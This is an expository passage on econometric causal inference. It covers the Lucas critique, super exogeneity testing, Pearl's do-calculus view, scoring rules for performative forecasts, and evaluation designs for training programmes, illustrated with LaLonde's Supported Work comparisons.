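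Castle and colleagues also ran simulations with many more variables. When relevant regressors had shifted, models that included them and predicted them from their own past were substantially more accurate than forecasts based only on the past of y. When only irrelevant regressors had shifted, models that had kept them wrongly predicted that y would move, and forecasts from the past of y alone were almost always better.

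## What happens when someone changes the regressor

In the simulations by Castle and colleagues, regressors shifted while their effects on the outcome stayed the same. A deliberate policy change can alter the relation between regressor and outcome. The regressor may lose its value as a signal, as the number of training places does when the ministry replaces its funding rule with a lottery. People may also change their behavior once they know the rule has changed, which is the subject of the Lucas critique.

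### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s economists often used large forecasting models to compare policies. They estimated the coefficients from past data, fed in a hypothetical path for taxes or government spending, and read off the predicted result. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such comparisons were invalid however well the models forecast. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

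1. The equations of an econometric model describe people's best decisions about things like spending, investment and production.
2. The best decision depends on how prices, incomes and taxes tend to behave, so people decide differently when that behaviour changes.
3. A change of policy therefore changes the equations.

A small model of inflation, simplified from one of Lucas's examples, shows how this happens. Let x_t be inflation and y_t the percentage by which output exceeds its trend:

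y_t = b(x_t − x_t^e) + e_t

x_t = m + ρx_{t−1} + v_t

Here x_t^e is the inflation people expected, and the shocks e_t and v_t are independent. Sellers produce more when inflation is unexpectedly high, because they partly mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. The second equation describes the inflation that government policy produces. If people know this policy rule, they expect inflation of m + ρx_{t−1}, and output is

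y_t = bx_t − bρx_{t−1} − bm + e_t.

An economist who regresses output on current and past inflation will estimate the coefficients b, −bρ and −bm. The last two contain parameters of the policy rule.

Suppose b is 0.5, m is 0.4 and ρ is 0.8, so that inflation averages 2%. The regression is then y_t = 0.5x_t − 0.4x_{t−1} − 0.2, and each extra point of permanent inflation seems to raise output by 0.1%. A government that believes this might raise m to 1.2, which takes average inflation to 6%, and expect output to stay 0.4% above trend. But once sellers expect 6% inflation, the constant falls from −0.2 to −0.6 and average output returns to trend. The regression correctly described the old data, and it would have kept forecasting well if the government had kept the same rule.

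Even b can change. In Lucas's version, b is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two variances start out equal and a more erratic policy triples σ², the ratio falls from a half to a quarter, because sellers learn that a high price for their product probably reflects general inflation.

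Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be, using work by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson on tax credits for business investment. Hall and Jorgenson had in effect assumed that firms thought every tax change was permanent. But governments use these credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to invest while it lasts. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that introducing a credit that is usually off for five years and on for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. A credit that comes and goes every other year would raise it about 7 times as much as predicted. Both figures assume firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought more realistic delays would probably reduce them.

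Lucas thought the critique was only occasionally important for short-run forecasting. People usually take time to adapt to a new policy, and forecasters re-estimate their equations and adjust the intercepts as errors appear. An income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary is an exception. Households that know it will end draw on savings instead of cutting spending in proportion, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once. An equation estimated before the surcharge will predict too large a fall in spending in the next quarter.

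Lucas's argument also depends on what people know about policy. If a government changes policy without announcing it or following any pattern, people learn about the change slowly, and Lucas saw no way to predict how their behaviour would then change. He thought economists could hope to predict a policy's effects only if it followed a rule that the public understood.

### Super exogeneity

Engle and colleagues gave a name to the case in which the conditional model survives a change in policy. A regressor is super exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and the parameters of the conditional model, λ₁, stay the same when the parameters of the marginal model, λ₂, change. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write the second requirement, invariance, as

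∂λ₁/∂λ₂ = 0 for every λ₂ in C,

where C is a stated class of changes. They restrict the claim to a class because no economic relation could survive every possible change. The demand for money might stay the same after a rise in interest rates, for example, but not after the abolition of cash.

Weak exogeneity does not guarantee invariance. It requires λ₁ and λ₂ to be variation free, which concerns the combinations of values they can take, not whether λ₁ changes when somebody changes λ₂. In the inflation model, an economist who fits the regression without imposing the theory can combine any coefficients with any values of m and ρ, so inflation is weakly exogenous for the coefficients. The coefficients still change when the government changes its rule.

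Whether a relation still holds after a change of policy depends only on invariance, which is also possible without weak exogeneity. In the cobweb model of farm prices, the harvest is not weakly exogenous for its effect on the price, β, if the economist assumes a stable market, because stability links β to the farmers' response, π. Suppose β is −0.5 and a new subsidy raises π from 0.8 to 1.2. The market is stable in both cases, and the subsidy gives buyers no reason to behave differently, so β stays at −0.5.

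### Looking for shifts that break the relation

To test for super exogeneity, researchers look for past changes in the behaviour of the regressor and check whether the conditional model changed at the same time. Let γ be the slope of the regression of y on x, and let β be the amount by which the average of y changes when the average of x rises by one. If the average of x shifts by λ, the regression predicts that y will change by γλ, but it actually changes by βλ. The intercept of the conditional model therefore moves by

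(β − γ)λ.

The labour agency's two worlds share a regression slope of 0.25 points per 100 places. In one, adding 100 places lowers unemployment by 0.2 points, and in the other it raises unemployment by 0.25. If the ministry now adds a fixed number of places every month, and the average rises by 400, the regression predicts that unemployment will rise by one point. That is correct in the second world. In the first, unemployment falls by 0.8 points and the intercept drops by 1.8. The analyst can therefore use the ministry's change to tell the two worlds apart.

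The test that Hendry and Santos propose doesn't require the analyst to know when shifts happened. It has four steps:

1. Model the regressor using its own past and the past of the other variables.
2. Find the periods that this model does not explain. The analyst creates an indicator for each period, equal to 1 in that period and 0 in all others. There are as many indicators as observations, so they cannot all enter the model together. In the simplest version, the analyst adds the indicators for the first half of the sample and notes which are significant, does the same for the second half, and then tests the two selected sets together.
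3. Add the indicators that remain to the conditional model for the outcome.
4. Use an F-test to check whether their coefficients in the conditional model are jointly zero. If they are not, the outcome moved by more or less than the regression implies in those periods, which is evidence against super exogeneity.

In simulations with more than 100 observations, large changes in the mean or variance of the regressor did not cause false alarms. The test can reject too rarely if the significance level in step 2 is very strict, because there may then be no indicators left to test.

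The test mainly detects location shifts. Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient in a two-variable system, moving the intercepts by at least 100 times the standard deviation of the errors, but kept the long-run averages of both variables the same. A standard test for constant coefficients, at the 1% level, rejected in fewer than 13% of samples. When they changed only the intercepts, by five standard deviations, the averages moved and the test rejected almost every time, even if the change lasted a single period. A new policy rule that leaves the regressor's average unchanged could therefore change the conditional model without anyone noticing for a long time.

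The next table shows how often Hendry and Santos's super exogeneity test detected a failure in simulations where the regression slope, γ, was 2. The failure is large when β is 1 and small when β is 1.75. The regressor's average shifted for the last 50 observations in samples of 300 and the last 20 in samples of 100. They used a 5% significance level in the longer samples and 2.5% in the shorter ones.

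| Shift in the regressor's average, in standard deviations | Large failure, 300 observations | Small failure, 300 observations | Large failure, 100 observations | Small failure, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 65% | 72% | 11% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 42% |

With 100 observations (25 years of quarterly data), the test usually misses a small failure even after a very large shift. When shifts are small, much of the difficulty is finding them. After a shift of one standard deviation, an analyst who already knew the dates would detect the large failure 99% of the time, compared with 3% for one who had to find them.

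### UK money demand and the evidence on the critique

Hendry and Santos applied the test to UK money demand between 1964 and 1989. The outcome was the real value of M1, a narrow measure of money. The regressors were total spending, inflation, and the interest people gave up by holding money, together with past values.

Hendry and Santos found ten unusual quarters, nine of them in the 1970s, using a 1% level in the models of these three regressors. Adding indicators for those quarters to the money equation gave an F-statistic of 1.28, well below the 5% critical value of about 1.95, so they did not reject super exogeneity. With a looser level of 2.5%, they kept 37 indicators and got an F-statistic of 1.67, which was just high enough to reject super exogeneity at the 5% level. They suspect that this was partly because so many indicators left few observations to estimate the rest of the model.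 They also searched the money equation itself and found five unusual quarters. Only one of these was also unusual in the models of the regressors: the second quarter of 1973, when the UK introduced value added tax. They conclude that the money equation depended at most slightly on the regressors' behavior, although with about 100 observations the test could easily have missed a small failure.

If the equation really was invariant, people did not change how they managed their money during a decade of oil shocks and high inflation. This need not mean that they ignored the future. Hendry and Santos suggest that spending, inflation and interest rates were so hard to predict that people simply expected the latest values to continue. Such a rule of thumb would undermine Lucas's second premise. In the inflation model, sellers who expect last quarter's inflation to continue will produce

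y_t = b(x_t − x_{t−1}) + e_t,

which no longer contains m or ρ. But they would probably abandon the rule if inflation rose every quarter and they were always caught out, so the equation would be invariant only to some policies.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, compiled a database of all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay, and recorded the evidence each one presented on the critique. They found virtually no empirical support for it, and numerous studies of various macroeconomic relations that refuted it. Many Keynesian economists had already reached a similar view in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, they dismissed the critique as a general principle with no relevance to practical modelling, and used econometric studies to support their case.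 Yet Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, note that economists now treat it as a fundamental principle of macroeconomics.

One reply to Ericsson and Irons is that earlier super exogeneity tests had relatively little power to detect the changes Lucas described, as Zacharias Psaradakis and Martin Sola claimed in 1996. The inflation model shows how. The government's new rule lowers the constant in the output equation by 0.4, which wipes out the entire gain in output that the government was hoping for. Suppose shocks to output have a standard deviation of 1, and an economist has 80 quarters of data before the change and 20 after it. The standard error of the estimated change in the constant is then at least 0.25, so the expected t-ratio is at most 1.6. Even an economist who knew the date of the change would miss it more often than not.

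A survey of citations also can't show that the critique is unimportant in untested cases, such as a new kind of tax credit. But Lucas's argument shows only that coefficients can change with policy, not by how much, so Ericsson and Irons were right to ask for measurements. If a test finds that an equation remained stable through large shifts, that is a reason to rely on it for similar changes.

### Pearl's objection and a reply

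Pearl objects to defining a causal property in terms of probability distributions, as Engle and colleagues tried to do, because he thinks a joint distribution carries no causal information. The labour agency's two worlds support his view. They have the same joint distribution of unemployment and places, but the number of places is super exogenous to the ministry's change only in the world where places raise unemployment.

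Pearl put two questions to econometricians: what could we do if we knew that a variable was super exogenous, and how could we tell from a fully specified model whether it was? Some replied that super exogeneity no longer played any role in econometrics. Others said that the 1983 article was one of the most important in the field, but that an answer would take volumes. Pearl's own answer is that a variable is super exogenous if

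P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

This is true if x is independent of all other causes of y, so there is no confounding. Researchers could then check for super exogeneity by inspecting a causal model or running an experiment.

Pearl's equation is easier to understand than the 1983 definition, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose the government in the inflation model unexpectedly sets this quarter's inflation to 3%. Output responds as the conditional model predicts, so Pearl's equation holds once we condition on past inflation. But if the government announces a permanent change in m, the conditional model changes, so inflation is not super exogenous to changes in the rule. Hendry similarly notes that a one-off shock to a policy instrument and a shift in its average can have different effects. Pearl could reply that announcing a new rule is an intervention on people's expectations, which a complete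 causal model would include as a separate variable. That is fair, but it means we cannot tell from the equation for x alone whether a regression will still hold under a new policy.

A confounded regression can also be invariant to some changes. In the example where weak labour demand leads the ministry to fund more training, the regression slope is +0.5 and the true effect is −0.5. If labour demand and the ministry's other reasons for funding places both become twice as variable, the slope stays at +0.5, but it changes under the lottery. Pearl's equation therefore matches super exogeneity only if C includes changes that set x independently of everything else that affects y.

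Hendry's approach offers a reply to the claim that distributions carry no causal information. Wars, oil shocks and policy changes mean that economic data rarely come from a single stable regime. Researchers can use these shifts to test whether a relation is invariant, just as the agency's analyst could tell the two worlds apart once the ministry added places. Hendry points out that changing a policy instrument almost always shifts its average, which is the kind of change the tests detect best. In 2016, Castle, Hendry and Andrew Martinez proposed a related test that could reveal a failure of invariance before a government acts on a faulty model.

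However, these tests still rely on an assumption about why the regressor shifted. If the ministry added places because a recession had begun, the recession would also raise unemployment, and the test could reject even if the regression slope was the true effect of training. To interpret the result, the analyst has to know that the shift was not caused by something else that affects unemployment, and Pearl is right that this cannot be learned from the distribution of the data.

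Past shifts may also be unlike the policy a government is planning. The UK money data end in 1989 because large building societies then began to convert into banks, which brought their deposits into M1. Earlier shifts in spending, inflation and interest rates could not have shown whether the equation would hold after that change. Similarly, an agency that has always offered between 800 and 1,200 training places can learn little from its records about what would happen if it offered 5,000 or made the courses compulsory.

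### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a forecast can change people's behaviour. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call a forecast correct if it matches the distribution of outcomes that follows its publication. Sometimes no such forecast exists. Suppose social distancing always prevents a large Covid outbreak that is otherwise certain, and officials impose it whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to distancing and no outbreak. Any other forecast leads to no distancing and an outbreak, so every probability the forecaster could publish is wrong.

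The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing one forecast for each policy, predicting an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it. This conditional forecast is correct whichever policy officials choose, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the distancing decision, and the decision and the outbreak have no common cause. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditioning variables block every connection between the forecast and the outcome.

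Even then, the usual ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage forecasters to lie. Suppose the labour agency can offer one of two courses. Half of the people who take course A find a job, compared with a quarter of those who take course B. A forecaster states the probability of finding a job after each course, and the agency offers the course with the higher probability. It then penalises the forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast for that course, f, and the outcome, which is 1 if a person finds a job and 0 otherwise.

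An honest forecaster leads the agency to offer course A and has an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that course A has a success rate of only 20%, but is honest about course B, leads the agency to offer course B and has an expected penalty of about 0.19. The penalty is lower because failure is more common on course B, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The agency offers the worse course, and since nobody takes course A, no result contradicts the lie. Unless the scoring rule allows for this, the forecaster does better by misleading the agency. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules cannot, in general, guarantee honest forecasts when forecasts influence decisions in arbitrary ways.

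One of the two proposed remedies is for the agency to pay the forecaster according to how many people find jobs, plus a bonus for accuracy. The forecaster then wants the agency to choose the better course, as long as the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference in success rates. To set the bonus, the agency has to know in advance that this difference is at least a certain size.

Alternatively, the agency could stop penalising forecasters for outcomes that are inherently hard to predict. If the true success rate is p, the expected penalty is

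(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the unpredictability of the outcome, which the dishonest forecaster reduced by steering the agency to course B. If n people take the chosen course and a share p̂ of them find jobs, the agency can estimate the first term alone, without bias, by

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

With this score, the forecaster gains nothing by steering people to the more predictable course. But the agency still can't penalise a false forecast for course A if nobody takes that course, so it would have to send at least a few people to each.

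Conditional forecasts are also less reliable if people respond to them directly. In the Covid example, people who read that an outbreak is likely without distancing might stay at home before officials act. The forecast would then affect the outbreak even if the policy stayed the same. Boeken and colleagues mention a different solution, which is to forecast only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect on the figures, as Bracher and co-authors did for Covid in 2021.

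## What identifies a causal effect, and what data on individuals add

An agency that sends every jobseeker on course B never finds out how they would have done on course A. Every causal question has this problem, because each person either takes a course or doesn't, and only one outcome can be observed. Records on individuals don't show the missing outcome directly, but they include people who went without training in the same months. Under some conditions, those people show what would have happened to the trainees without training.

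### Potential outcomes

Let W_i be 1 if person i takes a training course and 0 if not. Y_i(1) is what the person would earn after taking the course, and Y_i(0) is what the same person would earn without it. The effect of the course on that person is the difference between these two potential outcomes. Averaging over N people gives the average treatment effect:

ATE = (1/N) Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)].

This is E[y | do(1)] − E[y | do(0)] in the notation for interventions. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to other kinds of study in the 1970s. Imbens (2022) explains in *Causality in Econometrics* that potential outcomes turn causal inference into a missing-data problem, since one of the two values is always missing for each person.

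The table shows both values for four imaginary jobseekers, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Person | Earnings without the course | Earnings with the course | Effect | Takes the course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 14 | 15 | 1 | No |
| D | 16 | 17 | 1 | No |

The average effect is $1,500. The average effect on the people who take the course, known as the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), is $2,000. But a researcher who sees only actual earnings finds that trainees earn $7,000 and the others $15,000, so the course seems to cost people $8,000 a year. In general,

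E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = ATT + {E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0]}.

The term in braces is selection bias, the difference between what the two groups would have earned if nobody had trained. Here it is −$10,000.

Imbens values this notation partly because it requires researchers to state what manipulation could have revealed the missing outcome. It also separates treatments, such as a course, from attributes, such as age, that help predict earnings but nobody is considering changing. A regression may need to include age even if the coefficient on age has no causal meaning.

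### Why more data of the same kind do not help

A causal effect is identified when the assumptions and the distribution of the observed data together determine its value. Equivalently, Sims (1980) calls a model identified if different parameter values always imply different observable behaviour. Two systems of equations are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data. Engle, Hendry and Richard pointed out that an economist can replace a system with an observationally equivalent one in which the regressor is predetermined. The data therefore cannot show whether the regressor was predetermined in the original system.

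The labour agency's two worlds, in which training had opposite effects on unemployment, were such a pair of systems. Records on individual people can raise the same problem. Let x be the hours of training a person has had and y the person's later earnings, both measured from their averages and scaled to have a variance of 1. Suppose their covariance is −0.2. If the causal equation is y = βx + u, the observed variance and covariance imply

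β + Cov(x, u) = −0.2

β² + 2β·Cov(x, u) + Var(u) = 1.

There are two equations and three unknowns, so many combinations fit.

| Effect of training, β | Cov(x, u) | Var(u) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.21 |

If the variables are normally distributed, every row implies the same distribution of hours and earnings. The regressor is predetermined only in the top row, where training lowers earnings. In the bottom row, training raises earnings, but people with poor prospects get more of it. The regression slope of −0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 people and about 0.001 with a million. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the sum of β and Cov(x, u), but it doesn't help the researcher separate the two terms.

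When the outcome has natural limits, the data can at least rule out some answers. Suppose 30% of jobseekers take a course, and 60% of them find work, compared with 70% of those who don't take it. If everyone had trained, the share finding work could have been anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on what would have happened to the people who didn't train. If nobody had trained, it could have been between 49% and 79%. The average effect therefore lies between −61 and +39 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is 100 points wide whatever the sample size.

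Ragnar Frisch made a similar point in 1933, in his editorial for the first issue of *Econometrica*. He wrote that statistics were accumulating faster than ever but could not explain economic phenomena without theory. Much recent work relies less on a complete theory of the economy and more on knowledge of the assignment mechanism, Imbens's term for how people came to get the treatment. Each of the four designs below uses a different kind of knowledge about that mechanism.

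### Randomised assignment

Suppose the agency has more applicants than places and draws names by lottery. The draw has nothing to do with what applicants would earn, so W is independent of Y(0) and Y(1), and selection bias is zero on average. The average treatment effect among applicants is then

ATE = E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0],

and the researcher can estimate it by subtracting one group's average earnings from the other's.

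Statisticians have used such experiments to answer two questions. Ronald Fisher tested whether the treatment had any effect on anyone. If it had none, each person's outcome would be the same whoever won the lottery, so the researcher can work out every result the lottery could have produced. For example, there are 70 ways to choose four trainees from eight applicants, so if the training had no effect, the chance that the four trainees would be the four highest earners is 1 in 70. Neyman considered such tests to be of academic interest only. He instead estimated the average effect and its margin of error, which are usually what an agency needs to know.

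The US National Supported Work Demonstration was a large experiment of this kind. In the mid-1970s it offered temporary jobs and counselling to women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) describes how the programme chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. Trainees worked in crews of three to five for between 9 and 18 months, while the control group got no help from the programme. In the year before training, the average earnings of women in the two groups differed by $2.

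In 1979, after the programme had ended, women in the treatment group earned an average of $4,670 and women in the control group $3,819 (in 1982 dollars). The estimated effect is the difference, $851, with a standard error of $307. For men the estimate was $886 in 1978, with a standard error of $476. The 95% confidence interval for men runs from about −$50 to $1,820, so even the randomised estimate is quite uncertain.

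In many experiments, some lottery winners never start the course, and some losers find similar training elsewhere. The difference in averages then measures the effect of being offered a place, which is usually smaller than the effect of taking one. People also drop out of the study. The Supported Work evaluators scheduled a 27-month interview for 65% of participants, chosen at random, so this selection caused no bias. Of those scheduled, 72% of the treatment group and 68% of the control group completed the interview. If the missing controls had unusually good jobs, the experiment would overstate the effect. LaLonde compared the earlier characteristics of people who did and did not complete the interview, and concluded that any such bias was probably small.

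The formula also assumes that one person's training doesn't change another's outcome, an assumption that fails if trainees take jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have got.

### Difference-in-differences

Men in the Supported Work treatment group earned $2,910 more in 1978 than in 1975, while the control group's earnings rose by $2,063. A before-and-after comparison of the treatment group alone would therefore overstate the programme's effect. Subtracting the control group's increase from the treatment group's gives an estimated effect of $847, close to the $886 difference between the two groups' 1978 earnings.

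Researchers use the same subtraction when there has been no lottery. If the agency opens a course in one town, for instance, they might compare its jobseekers with those in a neighbouring town. The target is the average effect on the people who were treated:

ATT = {E[Y_after | W = 1] − E[Y_before | W = 1]} − {E[Y_after | W = 0] − E[Y_before | W = 0]}.

The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the course, average earnings in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups don't have to start at the same level. Suppose the earnings of person i in year t are

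Y_it = α_i + δ_t + τW_it + e_it,

where α_i is the person's usual level, δ_t is the state of the economy and τ is the effect of the course. Subtracting earlier from later earnings removes α_i, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes δ_t. The formula then gives τ, as long as the remaining errors e_it change by the same amount on average in both groups.

Training programmes often violate this assumption because people tend to join after a bad year. Economists call the fall in earnings before training Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who documented it in 1978. Women in the Supported Work treatment group earned an average of $854 two years before training and $393 the year before. Someone whose earnings drop from their usual $10,000 to $7,000 before they join a course may well earn $10,000 again a year later without help. If the comparison group's earnings are steady,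 the difference-in-differences estimate of the course's effect includes the whole $3,000 recovery.

The Supported Work data show how large this error can be. LaLonde replaced the women's control group with eight groups of women from national surveys. The simple difference-in-differences estimates ranged from $2,126 to $3,578, all at least two and a half times the $833 that the same calculation gave with the randomised control group.

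### Instrumental variables

Suppose the agency offers places by lottery but applicants decide whether to take the course. Of those who receive an offer, 60% take it, and 10% of those without an offer get in some other way. A year later, 52% of the people with an offer have a job, compared with 47% of those without one. Comparing people who took the course with people who didn't would bring back selection bias. But the offer is random, so the researcher can use it as an instrument.

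Let Z be 1 for people who receive an offer. The instrumental-variables formula is

effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[W | Z = 1] − E[W | Z = 0]),

which here is 5 points divided by 0.5, or 10 percentage points. The reasoning is that some people would take the course with or without an offer and others would refuse it either way, so the offer makes no difference to them. The five-point difference must come from the half of applicants who take the course only because they get an offer. For five points to be the average over everyone, the effect on that half must be ten.

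Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist named this quantity the local average treatment effect in 1994. It is the average effect for people whose decision to train depends on the instrument, and it may not apply to anyone else. The formula requires the instrument to be as good as random, to change how many people train, and to affect the outcome only through training. It also requires that an offer discourages no one from taking the course.

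The most common problem is that the instrument affects the outcome other than through the treatment. Suppose the offer letter also invites people to meet a job counsellor, and the meeting alone raises the job rate by two points. Only three of the five points then come from the course, so its true effect is six points rather than the estimated ten. The error is larger if few people respond to the offer. If offers raised participation by only 5 points instead of 50, the same two-point effect of counselling would add 40 points to the estimate. A larger sample would not reduce either error.

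Some instruments come from existing rules. In *The Use of Econometrics in Labour Research*, Chan and Márk describe how, in 1991, Angrist and Alan Krueger used birthdays to estimate the return to schooling. Under US school-entry and school-leaving rules, pupils born late in the year started school younger, so they had more schooling by the time they were old enough to leave. Chan and Márk also cite a review by Mark Rosenzweig and Kenneth Wolpin, who argued that using even such natural variation requires assumptions about behaviour, and that it is hard to say what an estimate measures without a model.

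A valid instrument can identify an effect even in a very small sample, though the estimate will be imprecise. According to Imbens, Jan Tinbergen used an instrument in 1930 to estimate the demand for potato flour from eight observations.

### Regression discontinuity

Eligibility rules often have a cut-off. Suppose the agency reviews its clients on 1 January and gives a place on a training course to everyone who has been out of work for at least 180 days. People who have been out of work longer usually find it harder to get a job, so comparing all eligible clients with all ineligible ones would be misleading. But people at 179 and 181 days are probably very similar, except that only the second group gets the course.

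With R as the number of days out of work, the effect at the cut-off is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = 180] = lim E[Y | R = r] as r falls to 180 − lim E[Y | R = r] as r rises to 180.

If 50% of clients just below the cut-off find a job within six months and 56% of those just above it do, the estimated effect is six percentage points. This is the effect on people who have been out of work for about 180 days, and it may be quite different for people who lost their jobs last week. If some eligible clients don't take the place, the researcher divides the jump in the job rate by the jump in participation, as with an instrument.

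The key assumption, continuity, is that without the rule, average potential outcomes would change smoothly at 180 days. This fails if clients can choose which side of the cutoff they are on, for example by turning down a job in December to qualify for a course in January. It also fails if something else changes at 180 days, such as a cut in unemployment benefit.

Even if the assumption holds, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve that the researcher fits on each side. Suppose the course has no effect, and the job rate is 60% at 90 days, 50% at 180 and 40% at 270, following the smooth curve

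50 − 10[(R − 180)/90]³.

A researcher who fits one straight line to clients between 90 and 180 days and another to those between 180 and 270 will find a false jump of four points at the cut-off. Using only clients within 45 days of the cut-off reduces the false jump to half a point, but it also halves the number of people, so the estimate is less precise. A very large set of individual records helps a lot here because the researcher can use only clients close to the cut-off and still have enough of them for a precise estimate.

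### What individual records contribute

National totals provide one observation per period. If unemployment falls in the month when the ministry adds training places, we can't tell from the total whether the places or a recovery caused the fall. Individual records include trained and untrained people in the same month, and a shock that affects both groups equally cancels out when we compare them. Records of past earnings also let researchers check whether the groups were similar beforehand, and large samples let them estimate effects separately for different kinds of people. Chan and Márk note that labour economics was one of the first fields to have such data, and that new methods often followed new sources. For example, the household panels of the 1970s, which interviewed the same families every year, made it feasible to remove each person's usual level of earnings.

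Shocks cancel only if they affect both groups equally. A recession that hits unskilled workers hardest will make a course for unskilled workers look worse than it is. More importantly, having records on untrained people doesn't make them comparable with trainees. Even a survey of a million people who chose their own training still has the two-variable problem described above.

### LaLonde's test

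LaLonde used the Supported Work experiment to test how well data on individuals can identify a causal effect without random assignment. Knowing the randomised result, LaLonde set the control group aside and estimated the effect with methods that an evaluator without an experiment might have used. The new comparison groups came from two national sources, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS) matched with Social Security earnings records. Some were broad samples, and others included only people who resembled the programme's participants in certain ways.

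The table gives the results for men, in 1982 dollars. The last column adjusts for earnings before training and all other available characteristics, such as age, schooling, race and marital status.

| Comparison group | Number of men | Difference in 1978 earnings | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for all characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised control group | 425 | 886 | 847 | 662 |
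| PSID household heads | 2,493 | −15,578 | 425 | −1,228 |
| PSID, not working in spring 1976 | 253 | −4,020 | 484 | −792 |
| PSID, not working in spring 1975 or 1976 | 128 | 697 | 242 | 397 |
| CPS, all men under 55 | 15,992 | −8,870 | 1,714 | −805 |
| CPS, not working in March 1976 | 1,283 | −4,095 | 226 | −319 |
| CPS, also poor in 1975 | 305 | −1,300 | −1,637 | 1,466 |

The broad CPS group has almost 38 times as many men as the control group, but the simple difference in earnings implies that the programme reduced participants' earnings by nearly $9,000 a year. That estimate is badly wrong despite its standard error of only $562. The men in the survey had earned $13,650 on average in 1975, and the trainees only $3,066. Adjusting for every available characteristic brings the estimates much closer to the experimental ones, but four of the six still have the wrong sign. Their standard errors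 are roughly $500 to $1,100, which LaLonde warned makes it hard to draw many conclusions from the men's results.

The women's results were more precise, and they show how difficult it is to choose between estimates without an experiment. An obvious check is whether the trainees and the comparison group earned the same before training, after adjusting for their characteristics. One comparison group, women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in 1976, passed this test, with earlier earnings within about $100 of the trainees'. Yet this group gave estimates of around $3,000, over $2,000 above the experimental result. A broader group of welfare recipients gave an estimate of $870, which was almost exactly right, but a careful evaluator would have rejected it because the group failed the test by about $1,500.

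LaLonde also tried a two-step method developed by James Heckman, which models people's decision to join as well as their earnings. It generally brought the estimates closer to the experimental ones, but they remained imprecise and varied widely. With the PSID household heads, one version gave $1,129 for women and −$1,333 for men.

### Better methods on the same records

One reply to LaLonde was that the methods were to blame. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed the data for men whose 1974 earnings were also known. They compared trainees only with similar men from the surveys, and came close to the experimental result. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews later research and tests a range of modern methods on the same data.

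These methods rely on two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same observed characteristics X, whether someone trains is unrelated to what they would earn without training:

W is independent of Y(0), given X.

The researcher can then use untrained people with the same X to stand in for trainees. Overlap means that such people exist, so the probability of training given X, called the propensity score e(X), is below 1 for every trainee. If the survey includes no untrained person with a trainee's history, the researcher can only extrapolate from people with different histories.

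The methods that Imbens and Xu describe as most favoured today are doubly robust. With n₁ trainees, one version estimates the effect on them by

(1/n₁) Σ [W_i − (1 − W_i) · e(X_i)/(1 − e(X_i))] · [Y_i − m(X_i)],

where m(X) is the predicted earnings of an untrained person with characteristics X. The formula compares actual earnings with that prediction, and then uses the prediction's errors among untrained people to correct it. Untrained people who look like trainees get more weight. A man in the survey with a propensity score of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and a man with a score of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01. The estimate is consistent if either the propensity score or the earnings prediction is right, but in both cases only if unconfoundedness holds.

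To improve overlap, Imbens and Xu also made trimmed samples by dropping trainees with no close match and keeping one man from the survey for each remaining trainee. This discards about 99% of the CPS men but reduces precision relatively little. Cutting the comparison group from 15,922 to 185, the number of trainees, raises the standard error of a simple difference in averages by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees was already the main limit on precision.

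| Sample | Experimental result | Estimates using survey men |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, full | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the experimental result |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | Clustered around the experimental result |
| PSID, full | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | All negative |

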